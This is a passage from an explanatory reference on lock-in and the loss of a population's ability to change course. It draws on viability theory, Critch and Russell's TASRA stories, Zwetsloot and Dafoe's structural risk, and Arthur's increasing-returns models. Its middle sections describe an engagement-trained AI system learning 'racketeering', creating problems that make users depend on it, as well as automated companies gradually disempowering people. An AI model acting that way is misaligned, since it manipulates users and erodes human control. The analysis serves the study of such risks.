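Here α and β are the rates of learning and forgetting, and ε is a small capacity to relearn from almost nothing, perhaps with the help of manuals and schools. Because learning is proportional to H + ε, people who have lost nearly everything relearn very slowly at first, even if the AI system disappears. The paper concludes that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. This looks exaggerated, because in the paper's own sensitivity test, cutting ε from 0.25 to 0.01 lengthened recovery only from 28 to 78 units of time. Any capability people regain speeds up the rest of their learning.

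People who delegate one skill might use the time to develop another. Park and colleagues tested this in a model with two skills. When the AI system could do only one and people put all the time they saved into the other, their total capability was modestly above the baseline. Both skills declined when the system could do both. The model doesn't include people becoming better at supervising the system, a skill that may matter more for response capacity than the one they gave up.

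None of this shows that real populations have such a threshold. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence supports the rates of skill loss in their model, but not its prediction of two stable states or a sudden collapse from one to the other.

### The states that still have a way back

Each of these models describes one way of losing an ability. *Viability theory*, a branch of mathematics that Jean-Pierre Aubin and his collaborators developed, provides a more general description. It asks from which states a system can remain acceptable if somebody chooses the right actions. Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017), in *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management*, define the *viability kernel* of a set Y of acceptable states, given a set U of available actions, as

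Viab_U(Y) = {y₀ in Y : some course of action from U, starting at y₀, keeps the system in Y forever}

For a population already in a bad state, the relevant set is the *capture basin*, which contains all the states from which some course of action reaches a chosen target in finite time. If the target is the set of acceptable states, the population can still return to them if and only if it is inside the capture basin. This depends only on whether a suitable course of action exists, not on whether the population is willing to take it.

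Both sets depend on U, so removing actions from U can shrink them a great deal, even though the system itself has not moved. Neither set can grow, because any course that uses only the remaining actions was already available.

Suppose the salt in the soil of the valley described at the beginning is measured in whole points, and harvests are acceptable up to 60. Heavy irrigation adds three points a year, sparing irrigation adds one, and dry farming lets the rain wash out two. While the farmers can do all three, every level from 0 to 60 is in the viability kernel. They can also return from 80 with ten years of dry farming, though harvests would be thin in the meantime. Now suppose the last person who knows how to farm without wells dies when the salt is at 20. Neither the soil nor that year's harvest changes. But the best remaining action, sparing irrigation, adds a point a year, so harvests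 will fail within about forty years whatever the farmers do.

We can calculate a viability kernel by striking out states one at a time. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) describes a procedure that starts with every state in which some action avoids immediate failure. It discards any action that leads out of this set, then any state that has no actions left, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. In the valley without dry farming, level 60 is removed first, because every action there leads to at least 61. Level 59 then has no action that stays within the set, so it is removed next, and so on down to 0, leaving the kernel empty. *The method of characteristics revisited* includes a theorem that if the kernel of a closed and bounded set is empty, there is a longest time that any path can stay inside the set. In the valley, this is about sixty years, starting from perfectly clean soil.

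We could also legitimately count the farmers' knowledge as part of the state, in which case the state did change. Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016) do something similar in *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*, where they count velocity as part of the state of a boat whose crew can change only its acceleration. If we do this with the farmers' skills, the kernel stays fixed and the valley moves out of it on the day the last dry farmer dies. The two descriptions are equivalent, but the second makes it clearer that measuring only salt leaves out part of the system.

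### Acceptable today, with no way to stay there

Heitzig and colleagues sort the states of a system by what management can still achieve from each. They picture humanity in a boat on a river, with sunny stretches where conditions are acceptable and dark stretches where they aren't. The boat drifts unless somebody rows, and some currents are too strong to row against. These are the regions that matter most here:

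| Region | Acceptable now? | What the available actions can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter | Yes | Conditions stay acceptable without any action |
| Glade | Yes | People can reach a shelter without leaving acceptable conditions |
| Lake | Yes | People can stay in acceptable conditions by constant effort, or reach a shelter by passing through unacceptable ones |
| Backwater | Yes | People can stay in acceptable conditions by constant effort, but can never reach a shelter |
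| Sunny abyss | Yes | Nothing prevents the system from ending up in unacceptable conditions for good |
| Trench | No | Nothing leads back to acceptable conditions |

Conditions are acceptable in five of the six regions, so a survey of how people are doing could not distinguish between those five. A population in a sunny abyss has already passed its point of no return although nothing has gone wrong yet, as in the valley when the last dry farmer dies.

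In one of the paper's examples, a dirty and a clean technology make the same product. Each becomes cheaper as its producers gain experience, so without intervention the one with more past production drives out the other. A subsidy for the clean technology can reverse this, but only if the dirty one isn't too far ahead. In some states of the model, use of the dirty technology is still below the agreed limit, but the subsidy can no longer keep it there, and it eventually exceeds the limit permanently. A government that waited until the limit was exceeded would act too late. The authors chose their examples for simplicity rather than realism, and a larger subsidy would presumably rescue some of these states.

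Harm can lag behind the point of no return for several reasons. Damage from salt or pollution, for example, may build up slowly. A population also needs its response capacity only when something goes wrong, so losing it does no harm until then, just as a town with no fire engine is no worse off until there is a fire. And where a service has taken over the work, its good results hide the decline in the population's own ability to do it.

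The lake is the hardest of these positions to deal with, because reaching long-term safety means accepting worse conditions first. The town in the toy model faces a similar choice after five years. If it takes its decisions back, their average value drops from about 1.00 to 0.62 before slowly recovering. If it leaves them with the company, nothing bad happens that year. Heitzig and colleagues describe the danger of staying in a lake as the risk that "the paddle breaks", meaning that people lose the ability to manage the system. A population in a backwater faces the same risk but can no longer reach a shelter. Their example is a "machine world" in which people control nature in minute detail and can keep conditions acceptable indefinitely, but have changed the ecosystem so much that it can never again look after itself. A town that depends entirely on the company is in a similar position,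 except that the company, rather than the town, has the ability to keep conditions acceptable.

The dividing curve can also move while the population stays the same. Huang and Vishnoi prove that more starting points lead to complete delegation as the AI system becomes more skilled. A better product may therefore put a learner on the wrong side of the curve even if the learner's skill and habits haven't changed.

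Harm can begin before the point of no return. The town that couldn't choose between a filter and a pipeline may drink polluted water for years while it is still able to change its voting rule. Once people have passed that point, more effort with the same means won't bring them back. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021), which analyses a lake next to a farm, shows states from which even the most severe control cannot keep the system within its limits. But any such finding depends on which actions are available, and people may find new ones. If someone bred a grain that tolerates salt, for example, the valley's kernel would no longer be empty. *Comparison Theorem for Viability Kernels via Conic Preorders* (2020) notes that a viability kernel is hard to compute in general, even when the equations are known. For a whole society, we have neither the equations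 nor a complete list of actions, so anyone who says it has passed its point of no return is guessing that people won't be able to invent a way back.

### Losing the ability to notice the loss

Checking a service often takes some of the same skill as providing it. Suppose the water company gets one decision in ten wrong, and the townspeople recognise a share of its mistakes equal to their capacity, c. When c is 0.8, they see the company fail 8 per cent of the time. When c has fallen to 0.1, they see it fail 1 per cent of the time. The company now seems to fail an eighth as often, although its work is no better, and the council has even less reason to train its own staff.

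In Huang and Vishnoi's model, overestimating the AI system's skill enlarges the set of starting points that lead to complete delegation. They assume this error does not depend on the learner's skill. If it grows as skill declines, as it does in the town, the tendency to delegate should be even stronger.

Ordinary work may not reveal a decline in people's capacity to respond. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) simulates people who learn much less from a task when AI assists them and may also lose ability through disuse. Its hypothesis is that they can keep performing acceptably under routine conditions while becoming less able to handle harder or unfamiliar problems. If so, a test made up of routine tasks would not detect the decline.

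Another possible warning, drawn from ecology, is slower recovery from small disturbances, which often occurs in systems close to a tipping point. Park and colleagues suggest monitoring people's skills for this. But not every threshold gives such a warning. In the toy model, a town that delegates 20 per cent closes a tenth of the gap between its capacity and 0.8 every year, whether that capacity is 0.79 or 0.51. Someone would also have to keep measuring the skills, and a town might delegate that job too.

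People who lack a skill can still notice some failures. Residents who know nothing about pumps can tell when the tap runs dry. The loss is hardest to detect when mistakes take years to show or look like bad luck, as with the tasteless solvent. Even then, a town can find out whether its staff could run the waterworks by asking the company to stand aside for a week. The trial would cost money and might go badly, and the better the company's record, the harder it would be to persuade the council to approve it.

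## Lock-in by intent and lock-in by structure

When the town's waterworks flooded, nobody set out to make the town depend on the company. The council wanted working pumps, and the company wanted a contract. But suppose the company's manager had seen early on that the town would come to depend on the company, and had installed pumps that only his crew could repair so that the council would have to renew the contract. The town's staff would have lost their skills in either case, and the residents might not have noticed any difference. The manager's plan would still matter to a court, and to anyone working out how the town could regain control of its waterworks.

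*Lock-in by intent* is lock-in that some agent brings about or maintains because it wants the path fixed. *Lock-in by structure* results from incentives, feedbacks or lost abilities, with no agent aiming at it. The manager is hard to place because he wanted the town to be weak but cared only about the next contract. It helps to split the question of intent into three:

1. Did anyone intend to harm the population?
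2. Did anyone intend to fix the path?
3. Did anyone intend to weaken the population's response capacity?

For the manager, the answers are no, no and yes. Here, someone intends harm if harming people is their goal or their means of reaching it. An extortionist who smashes a shop window intends harm even if he only wants money. A metalworks owner who knows that his tanks leak, and would rather they didn't, is harder to classify because he foresees harm but doesn't use it as a means.

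Leaving response capacity aside for a moment, the other two questions give four combinations:

| | Someone intends harm | Nobody intends harm |
|---|---|---|
| Someone intends to fix the path | A totalitarian regime that jails its critics and means to rule forever | A well-meaning guardian who writes a constitution and forbids anyone to amend it |
| Nobody intends to fix the path | A gang that extorts money from shopkeepers until there is none left, then moves on | An arms race between countries that would all rather spend the money on something else |

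Lock-in by intent requires only that someone wants the path fixed, so the guardian is an example, however kind he is. The gang is an example of lock-in by structure. No one wanted the town's decline to be permanent, but it may be if the best shopkeepers leave and nobody can restart the market after the gang has gone.

Guardians have sometimes understood that lasting institutions could preserve their mistakes along with their wisdom. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* quotes John Adams, who predicted in 1787 that America's new institutions would not wholly wear out for thousands of years. Adams concluded that they had better begin right, because people who set out wrong "will never be able to return, unless it be by accident".

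The arms race is an example of what Assadi calls an *evolutionary future*, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Competition alone doesn't meet this definition, since businesses, for example, compete for customers under rules that somebody adopted for a purpose. Assadi also counts a compromise as chosen, even if it leaves everyone a little dissatisfied. An evolutionary future need not be bad, because the definition concerns only how it comes about.

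Any of the four cases can involve a deliberate attack on response capacity. The totalitarian regime closes newspapers so that people won't notice its failures, and breaks up meetings so that they can't agree on what to do. The guardian leaves people free to notice problems, devise responses and agree on them, and removes only their legal power to act on one subject. The gang might beat up whoever tries to organise the shopkeepers. In the arms race, a government might classify its military spending to hide it from the enemy and unintentionally stop its own citizens from noticing how much the race costs them.

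### Ord's three dystopias

Ord divides unrecoverable dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. According to the entry on dystopia in the EA Forum, an online forum of the effective altruism movement, no inhabitants want an *undesired dystopia*, some want an *enforced dystopia*, and most want a *desired dystopia*.

Enforced dystopias are the kind familiar from fiction, such as Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and the entry suggests North Korea as a stable local example. These mostly belong with the totalitarian regime in the table. But a few people can want a bad system for its short-term benefits to them without caring whether it outlives them, so an enforced dystopia could also arise from the gang's kind of exploitation.

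For undesired dystopias, the entry uses a thought experiment by the blogger Scott Alexander. A society has two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and if anyone breaks either rule, everyone else must unite to kill that person. Every citizen hates the system, and they would be free if they all stopped at once. But anyone who refuses the shocks, or refuses to help kill someone who has refused, is killed. This belongs in the same cell as the arms race, even though someone may well have intended harm when writing the rules, because who wrote them no longer affects why people obey.

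Desired dystopias don't fit into a single cell. In the entry's example, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, people hand over more and more activity to AI systems or digital copies of minds, and competition favours those that function without consciousness. This eventually produces a rich and complicated civilisation in which nobody feels anything. Its inhabitants might insist that their lives are worth living, but no one planned to remove consciousness or keep it out. But a ruler could also create lock-in by intent by deliberately producing a population that approves of his rule. Ord's division concerns only whether people want to live in a certain world, not whether anyone intends to bring it about or make it last.

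Whether a world counts as a dystopia also depends on one's moral theory. The entry notes that if everybody permanently lived as well as today's most privileged people, a classical utilitarian might still call the world a dystopia, because far better lives would have been possible. A guardian could therefore lock in a world that he and all his subjects consider excellent and, on this view, destroy most of its potential value.

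### Misuse, accident and structure

Writers on AI often divide its risks into *misuse*, where people use a system to do something wrong, and *accidents*, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that this division leaves out many risks and encourages people to look only at the last step before the harm. They add a *structural* perspective on how technology changes the situation in which people make decisions, and how that situation affects the technology.

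Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which contributed to a war that came largely from defensive decisions and uncertainty. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. If this interpretation is right, the railways made war more likely even though they worked as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a similar possibility for AI. If better data processing allowed a country to find its rival's hidden missiles, the rival might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, even if both governments were competent and wanted peace.

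To separate the perspectives, they imagine changing the behaviour of one person or organisation. If a terrorist lost interest or an engineer took more care, a harm due mainly to misuse or accident would become much less likely. In a structural case, changing any one agent would leave the risk about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

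An accident can have structural causes. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, and commentators initially blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers worried that a car that braked too readily would look bad beside competitors' cars, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. More skilled engineers might have helped, but the pressure to take risks would have remained.

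Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, rates each risk on several separate dimensions instead of assigning it to one category. These include whether anyone intends the harm and whether it comes about through a simple chain of causes or through feedback loops and cascades, often called structural. Under such a scheme, a risk can be both intentional and structural, as when a speculator deliberately starts a run on a weak bank.

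The literature appears to agree less about who or what causes a harm, and whether it is intended, when the harm involves many agents than when it involves misuse. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks collected from earlier classifications, records whether each source attributes a risk to people or to AI, and whether it treats the risk as intentional. For disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale, 68 per cent of the entries describe people acting intentionally. For risks from several AI systems interacting, no combination of cause and intent accounts for more than 32 per cent. These figures measure how people write about the risks and don't show how the harms would come about.

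### Classifying harm by who is accountable

Critch and Russell (2023) make a finer division in *TASRA*, which classifies ways AI could harm a whole society. They model it on safety engineers' fault trees, with a yes-or-no question at each branch so that every possible case falls into a category. They ask whether a unified group is mainly accountable for creating the technology, whether its creators expected it to have a major impact, whether they expected harm, whether they intended harm, and whether they were acting for a state.

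| Type | What puts a case here | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Diffusion of responsibility | No unified group is mainly accountable | Trading algorithms from many firms interact and crash the stock market |
| 2. Bigger than expected | The creators did not expect a major impact | A free advice chatbot becomes so popular that groups of friends quit their jobs together |
| 3. Worse than expected | The creators expected a major impact but not serious harm | A tool for negotiating treaties leaves governments with agreements too complicated to manage without it |
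| 4. Wilful indifference | The creators expected harm and accepted it as a side effect | A company keeps a profitable design that creates problems for its own users |
| 5. Criminal weaponisation | Creators who don't act for a state intend harm | Terrorists build an AI system to attack people |
| 6. State weaponisation | Creators acting for a state intend harm | A government uses AI in a civil war |

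The detailed examples are fictional except for the 2010 market crash, which wiped more than a trillion dollars off American shares within minutes. People were able to step in and reverse that damage. Critch and Russell's story of a "production web" describes a diffuse harm that people can't reverse. Competing companies automate their management and then their other work, because those that keep human staff can't match their automated competitors' prices. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, until together they can operate without outside input. For years this makes almost everyone better off. By the time people agree that the companies no longer serve them, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't stop them safely. The story resembles *gradual disempowerment*, the hypothesis that people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them, with nobody seizing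 power.

Critch and Russell designed their classification to show where risks of harm come from and which policies might help, and it does this well. But none of its questions is about whether anyone intended to lock in a course. A guardian who sets up AI-run institutions to enforce a bad constitution would fall under "worse than expected" if he expected it to do only good. So would the company in another of their stories, whose email assistant gradually makes its users distrust one another. Yet the guardian has tried to prevent anyone from correcting his mistake, while the company would be glad to learn of its mistake and correct it.

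Their discussion is more helpful on whether anyone meant to weaken a population. They point out that an AI system trained to keep users engaged may learn a kind of "racketeering", creating new problems for users that make them rely on it more. The treaty tool does this by settling one short-term dispute after another to everyone's satisfaction while the agreements between governments grow ever more complex. The manager with the special pumps got a similar result on purpose, but no one at the company wants governments to become helpless. The training process is an optimizer, and it can still produce helpless customers if they score well on its measure, much as a grain market can favour a crop that ruins the soil.

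### Three tests

We often can't find out what people intended, especially when they are dead or there are thousands of them. The following tests, which are this reference's own, look at what keeps a path going instead:

- *Removal*: does the path persist if the actor who benefits from it disappears?
- *Substitution*: does it persist if a well-meaning successor takes over that actor's position?
- *Repair*: when something disturbs the path, does someone act to restore it?

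Removal and substitution are usually thought experiments, though one of them sometimes happens in practice, as when an actor dies or goes bankrupt. They extend Zwetsloot and Dafoe's idea of changing one agent at a time. We need both because an actor may disappear and leave behind power that no one else can use, or may stay in office and turn out to be unable to change anything.

| Case | Removal: does the path persist? | Substitution: does the path persist? | Repair: does anyone restore it? |
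|---|---|---|---|
| Totalitarian regime | Often not | Often not | Yes, to keep the regime in place |
| Guardian's constitution | Yes | Yes | Yes, to uphold the constitution |
| Gang's exploitation | Usually not | No | Only while it pays |
| Arms race | Yes | Yes | Yes, to keep up with rivals |
| Irrigated valley | Yes | Yes | No |

If a dictator and his inner circle vanish, or a reformer inherits their power, there is a fair chance that the regime will change. It may not, because the secret police may remove the reformer. The removal test also doesn't measure how hard it would be to remove the actor. Removing the Nazis took a world war, and Minardi (2020), in *The grim fate that could be ‘worse than extinction’*, asks how much more permanent their power could have been if they had built the atomic bomb before the United States.

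The guardian's constitution is also lock-in by intent, but the tests give a very different result. The guardian might have died a century ago, and a kind successor would be as bound by the text as a cruel one, so somebody who used only the removal and substitution tests would conclude that the lock-in was structural. The repair test shows that it is intentional, because people still carry out the guardian's intention after his death. If a town council passes a law that conflicts with the constitution, judges strike the law down because they believe they have a duty to uphold the constitution.

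The gang will punish a shopkeeper who stops paying, but only to protect this month's income. If the gang leaves, or a leader with a conscience takes over, the extortion ends, though the town may not recover if it has lost too much of its trade. The tests should therefore be applied separately to the exploitation and to the decline it causes, because after a certain point the decline, unlike the exploitation, no longer depends on the gang.

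Weapons manufacturers are the obvious beneficiaries of the arms race, but if one of them closed, governments would buy from another. A new president who wanted peace would face the same rivals as her predecessor and would probably keep arming. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary quoted by Zwetsloot and Dafoe, expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and their faster machines put it at a disadvantage. If every country truthfully held that position and believed that the others did too, there would be no race. Replacing all the leaders at once might help, but the new leaders would still need a way to check on one another.

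On its own, the repair test is misleading here. A country that falls behind hurries to catch up, which restores the race, although it only wants to be safe. In the society of electric shocks, people act at once to restore the system whenever somebody defies it, although they all hate it. So we should also ask whether those who restore the path would still do so if they were certain that everyone else had stopped. The dictator and the constitutional judges would, but the frightened government and the citizens of the electric-shock society would not.

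The valley from the beginning of this reference is in the same cell as the arms race, since nobody intended either harm or permanence. But nobody in the valley defends the path, and the farmers would welcome a neighbour's help in leaving it. They stay on it because they have lost the ability to change, so knowledge from outside could help them leave. It would do very little to end the arms race, which continues because each country fears stopping first.

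### Cases that combine intent and structure

A structural weakness creates an opportunity for exploitation. Suppose the water company runs the town's supply honestly for twenty years. Then a new owner buys it and triples the bills because he knows nobody in town could take over. He intends to exploit the residents, but he did nothing to make them dependent. If he went bankrupt, the bills would stop, but the town would lose its water. If a generous owner replaced him, the bills would fall, but the next owner could raise them again. By these tests, the high bills result from intent and the dependence results from structure. Residents who blame everything on the owner may be satisfied with getting rid of him, which would leave them just as vulnerable.

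Nobody was plotting to exploit the town before the new owner arrived, so the only warning was the town's declining ability to run its own waterworks. A population that looks only for enemies will overlook such a weakness until somebody takes advantage of it.

Lock-in can also change from intentional to structural. Suppose a tyrant rules through informers, each of whom reports anyone who fails to inform. If he dies and no one replaces him, the informers may go on reporting one another because each expects the others to, and the rest of the population would notice little change. The tyrant would have restored the system if everyone else had stopped, but after his death nobody wants it, and it survives as the society of electric shocks does. An outsider could tell when this change had happened only by learning what the participants would do if they were no longer afraid.

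*Wilful indifference* falls between the columns of the table. In Critch and Russell's story, a company called X-corp automatically tests variations of its product and keeps whichever attract the most users. This process comes to favour versions that gain users by leading existing ones to create problems for each other that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees object, but the company keeps postponing changes to a profitable design. An outside audit is inconclusive, since no law requires the system to be intelligible and perhaps nobody could make it so. X-corp didn't set out to harm anyone, but its managers had enough warning to investigate and chose not to.

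The substitution test is the most useful one for cases like this. If a conscientious owner could run X-corp differently and stay in business, then its managers' indifference sustains the harm, and pressure on them may be enough. If competitors with the same design would drive that owner out of the market, the managers' indifference makes little difference, and only a rule that binds all the companies would help. The same test applies to the metalworks, where the owner may easily afford new tanks, or a rival with leaking tanks may be undercutting him.

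Commenters on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post about how people classify existential risks from AI, noticed that negligence of this kind falls between misuse and accident. One commenter, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, adds that the labels also assign blame. People called the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still held Boeing responsible, but calling a problem "structural" sounds to him like saying that no particular person or organisation did anything wrong. This gives the managers of X-corp a reason to prefer the word "structural". They could be right that competition left them no choice, but that is a claim about their market, and somebody can check it.

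The hardest case is a population that someone has designed or raised to approve of its own lock-in. In the Forethought essay on persistent path-dependence, MacAskill argues that a dictator with advanced AI probably wouldn't need to rule by fear. Most new minds would be designed, and he could give them preferences that made them endorse him. He would have no reason to watch citizens he knew would never rebel. MacAskill also describes how this could happen without a dictator. If moral progress depends on new generations whose elders haven't settled their views for them, then people who can choose their successors' values may end that progress by passing on the norms of their own time. They would mean no harm, and perhaps wouldn't think of what they were doing as lock-in.

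None of the three tests works well on such a population. The path continues after the ruler's death because people like it. A well-meaning successor might keep everything as it is out of respect for their wishes. If something disturbs the arrangement, the citizens restore it, and would do so even if they were certain nobody would punish them for refusing. A free people that had thought hard about its institutions and was happy with them would give the same results. To tell the two apart, we need to know how people came to approve and whether any evidence or argument could still change their minds.

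Upbringing rarely works as reliably as MacAskill's imagined design. Parents have always tried to pass on their values, and children have often rejected them. A population merely raised to approve of its course may still contain people who could change it, as long as they can speak out. Ord observes that truth is only one of the things that help an idea spread, and that it matters more where people encourage rigorous debate, so he suggests a culture of debate as one protection. Such a culture would protect people from drifting into a bad consensus, but it would not help minds designed to be unable to doubt.

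### Does intent matter to the people who are locked in?

One could argue that whether lock-in was intended makes no difference to the victims. Solvent in a well damages the kidneys equally whether someone poured it in or let it leak. Ord's formula for the value of the future has no term for intent. If two populations face the same bad path and have the same chance of leaving it, the fact that only one has a tyrant is no reason to help that one first. This argument helps correct people's tendency to find villains more alarming than incentives.

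However, the two populations will seldom have the same chance of escape. A tyrant can watch for escape attempts and respond to them. If his subjects find a way around the censors, he can block it, so a method that works once may not work again. Salt in the soil doesn't react to the farmers' plans, so a better grain would keep working. In other respects a tyrant is the easier obstacle, because he can die, lose a war, accept a bribe or change his mind, whereas nobody can end an arms race just by changing their mind. Intent may make no difference to how much a population suffers now, but it affects how the population could get out and how long a given way out will stay open.

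The distinction also affects responsibility. Punishing a gang or suing an owner may deter others, but spreading the blame for an arms race over millions of taxpayers deters no one. Critch and Russell based their classification on accountability partly because it helps to identify where new risks might emerge. The warning signs differ too. Someone worried about lock-in by intent would look for secret plans, arrests of critics and laws that forbid their own repeal. A structural lock-in may develop without any of these. Its signs are falling skills, fewer alternative suppliers, and people saying that they would stop if others did.

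The strongest reason to care about intent may be that it affects the choice of remedy. For intentional harm from AI, Chin lists measures such as checking customers' identities, detecting malicious use and protecting models from theft. For unintentional harm, Chin lists better accountability and analysis of the causes of past failures. For structural risks, Chin lists methods that examine a whole system and rules that constrain how its parts depend on one another. Checking customers' identities would not have slowed the production web, because every customer was a legitimate business.

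Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that when a situation pushes everyone towards risky action, coordinating a change in people's behaviour is often the most effective policy and sometimes the only one. This requires people to agree on the problem and where to draw the line, to be able to monitor whether anyone crosses it, and to be willing to punish those who do. They cite the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as evidence that this is possible. But these requirements closely resemble the components of response capacity, so the populations that most need a coordinated remedy may be the least able to carry one out.

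Mistaking one kind of lock-in for the other can lead people to choose a remedy that fails or backfires. If citizens blame an arms race on a warmongering president and vote her out, the race will continue. If they treat a tyrant's rule as a coordination problem and invite him to help solve it, he will use the talks to find out who his opponents are. Even a correct diagnosis can lead to a dangerous remedy. Assadi discusses world government as one of the few things that could stop harmful competition between states, but warns that attempts to stop such competition might create serious risks of their own. A government strong enough to end every arms race could also forbid amendments to its constitution, and no rival state would be left to challenge it.

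## Traps in economics, ecology and competition

The farmers in the valley have lost the means to leave their path, while the countries in an arms race could leave theirs but are afraid to go first. Other populations are stuck only because they would have to give up a lot to leave. Economists, ecologists and students of competition have developed several theories of how people get stuck in these ways without anyone planning it. For each theory, we can ask whether people have lost the ability to leave or could still leave by giving something up.

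### Technologies that improve with use

Some products become more attractive as more people use them. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) illustrates this with an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers have no reason to prefer either side of the road. At first they drive on both. A chance event, such as a dog running into the road, might then put one side far enough ahead that everybody joins it and stays there, even if the other side would have been better in the long run.

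His formal model has two new technologies, A and B, that compete to replace an obsolete one. Buyers arrive one at a time. Half are of type R, who naturally prefer A, and half are of type S, who naturally prefer B, but they arrive in random order. Each buys whatever pays more that day and keeps it. Both technologies improve with use, because the experience of early users goes into later designs. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, where n(A) and n(B) count the earlier adopters of each technology:

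| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| R buyer | 10 + n(A) | 8 + n(B) |
| S buyer | 8 + n(A) | 10 + n(B) |

If the first three buyers are all of type R, they choose A. An S buyer who comes next would get 11 from A and only 10 from B, so she chooses A too, which gives the next S buyer even more reason to do so. Once A leads by more than 2 users, S buyers prefer it, as R buyers already do, so everyone picks A from then on. Likewise, everyone picks B if it gets more than 2 users ahead.

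Until then, the lead goes up or down by one with each buyer, like a running count of heads and tails. If buyers who would get the same payoff from both technologies follow their natural preference, the contest lasts nine buyers on average. If the first buyer is type R, A's chance of winning rises from one-half to two-thirds. Someone who knew all the payoffs but not the order in which buyers arrive could predict that one technology would take over, but not which one.

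Lock-in does not happen if a technology gets worse as more people adopt it. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as builders use up the best sites for dams. When one such technology takes the lead, the alternative becomes more attractive, so the two share the market and early accidents stop mattering.

The technology that wins can be much worse than the one that loses if the two improve at different rates as more people adopt them. Suppose all buyers are alike, and that A is worth 10 + n(A) to a buyer and B is worth 8 + 3n(B), where n is the number of earlier buyers of each. The first buyer picks A, and so does everyone after. The eleventh buyer gets 20, but would have got 38 from B if the first ten had chosen it. Switching alone would give her only 8. A government would have to pay her more than 12 to switch, and that amount rises by one with every further buyer of A. A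 smaller subsidy would have no effect. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), the published version of the model, adds that buyers' expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in more likely.

The model leaves out some obvious ways to escape lock-in. Buyers cannot wait to see which technology improves, and nobody owns either one. A company that owned B would have good reason to sell it at a loss to the first few buyers. Arthur simplified the model deliberately, but as a result it shows how lock-in can happen rather than how often it does.

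Every buyer in the model can still choose B and knows exactly what return it would give; buyers lack only a way to coordinate their choices.

### QWERTY and the three degrees of path dependence

The typewriter keyboard became the standard example of this kind of lock-in after David wrote about it in 1985. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis summarise and criticise his account in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. In his account, the QWERTY layout is much worse than one August Dvorak designed. Typists don't learn Dvorak's layout because few machines have it, and few machines have it because few typists have learned it. David also repeated a claim that typists who retrained would recover the cost within ten days of starting.

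Liebowitz and Margolis had already disputed this history in a 1990 paper. Even without their evidence, the ten-day figure is hard to reconcile with the theory. If the figure were right, a company with a hundred typists could buy a hundred Dvorak machines, retrain its staff and soon profit, without waiting for anyone else to switch. It is harder to explain why nobody took advantage of an alternative when it is supposed to be much better.

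More generally, they complain that writers on path dependence treat three different claims as one. They illustrate the claims with home video recorders. Owners wanted to swap tapes and rent films, so one format was likely to win, and VHS beat Beta.

- *First-degree* path dependence means only that early choices had lasting effects. If the two formats were equally good, the victory of VHS was arbitrary but harmless.
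- *Second-degree* path dependence means that people regret the outcome but could not have known better. This would be the case if Beta had later turned out to have advantages that nobody could have foreseen.
- *Third-degree* path dependence means that the outcome is inefficient and a feasible remedy exists or once existed. For example, most buyers might have preferred Beta all along, with each unaware that the others did too.

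Liebowitz and Margolis deny that VHS was the worse format. They accept that the first two kinds are common, but argue that only the third involves an avoidable market error, and that this kind is very hard to establish. They conclude that if people have not switched together because arranging it would cost too much, switching isn't worth it.

This is a reasonable way to judge markets, but it doesn't show whether a population can change course. If nobody could have known about the salt when the wells went in, the path of the farmers in the valley is second-degree, which Liebowitz and Margolis do not consider inefficient in any meaningful sense. The farmers are still stuck, and the lack of a feasible way out today even counts against calling their path a present mistake. By this standard, a population may seem to have less to complain about when it has fewer options left.

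Treating coordination as one more expense also hides the difference between two obstacles to change. Puffert notes that a track gauge is more valuable to a railway when more of the railways it connects with use it. A railway that changes its gauge alone must pay to move its rails and also loses its connections. An agreement with its neighbours would solve only the loss of connections, while a subsidy for the track would cover only the cost of moving the rails.

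In one version of the theory, people do become less able to notice that they should switch technologies, though they are still free to do so. Liebowitz and Margolis describe a model by Robin Cowan in which nobody knows at the start how good each technology is. Using a technology both improves it and shows how good it is, so people may settle on the worse one and never learn enough about the other to realise their mistake.

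### Carbon lock-in

In a market like Arthur's, only users' choices keep a technology in place. Energy systems are harder to change because companies, governments and engineers have all adapted to the existing technology and to one another. Gregory Unruh introduced the term *carbon lock-in* in 2000 to describe how this keeps industrial economies dependent on fossil fuels.

Lock-in arises partly from money that companies have already spent. Suppose electricity from a new coal power station costs 70 a unit, including construction, and electricity from a new wind farm costs 50. A company that is about to build would choose wind. But a company that already has a coal station may be able to run it for 30 a unit, so it keeps burning coal. Liebowitz and Margolis regard this as ordinary first-degree path dependence, since it would be wasteful to scrap equipment that still produces cheaply. That assumes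 the owner bears all the costs. If each unit of coal power also does 25 worth of damage to other people, keeping the old station costs society 55 a unit and replacing it with wind would cost 50, but the company still saves money by burning coal.

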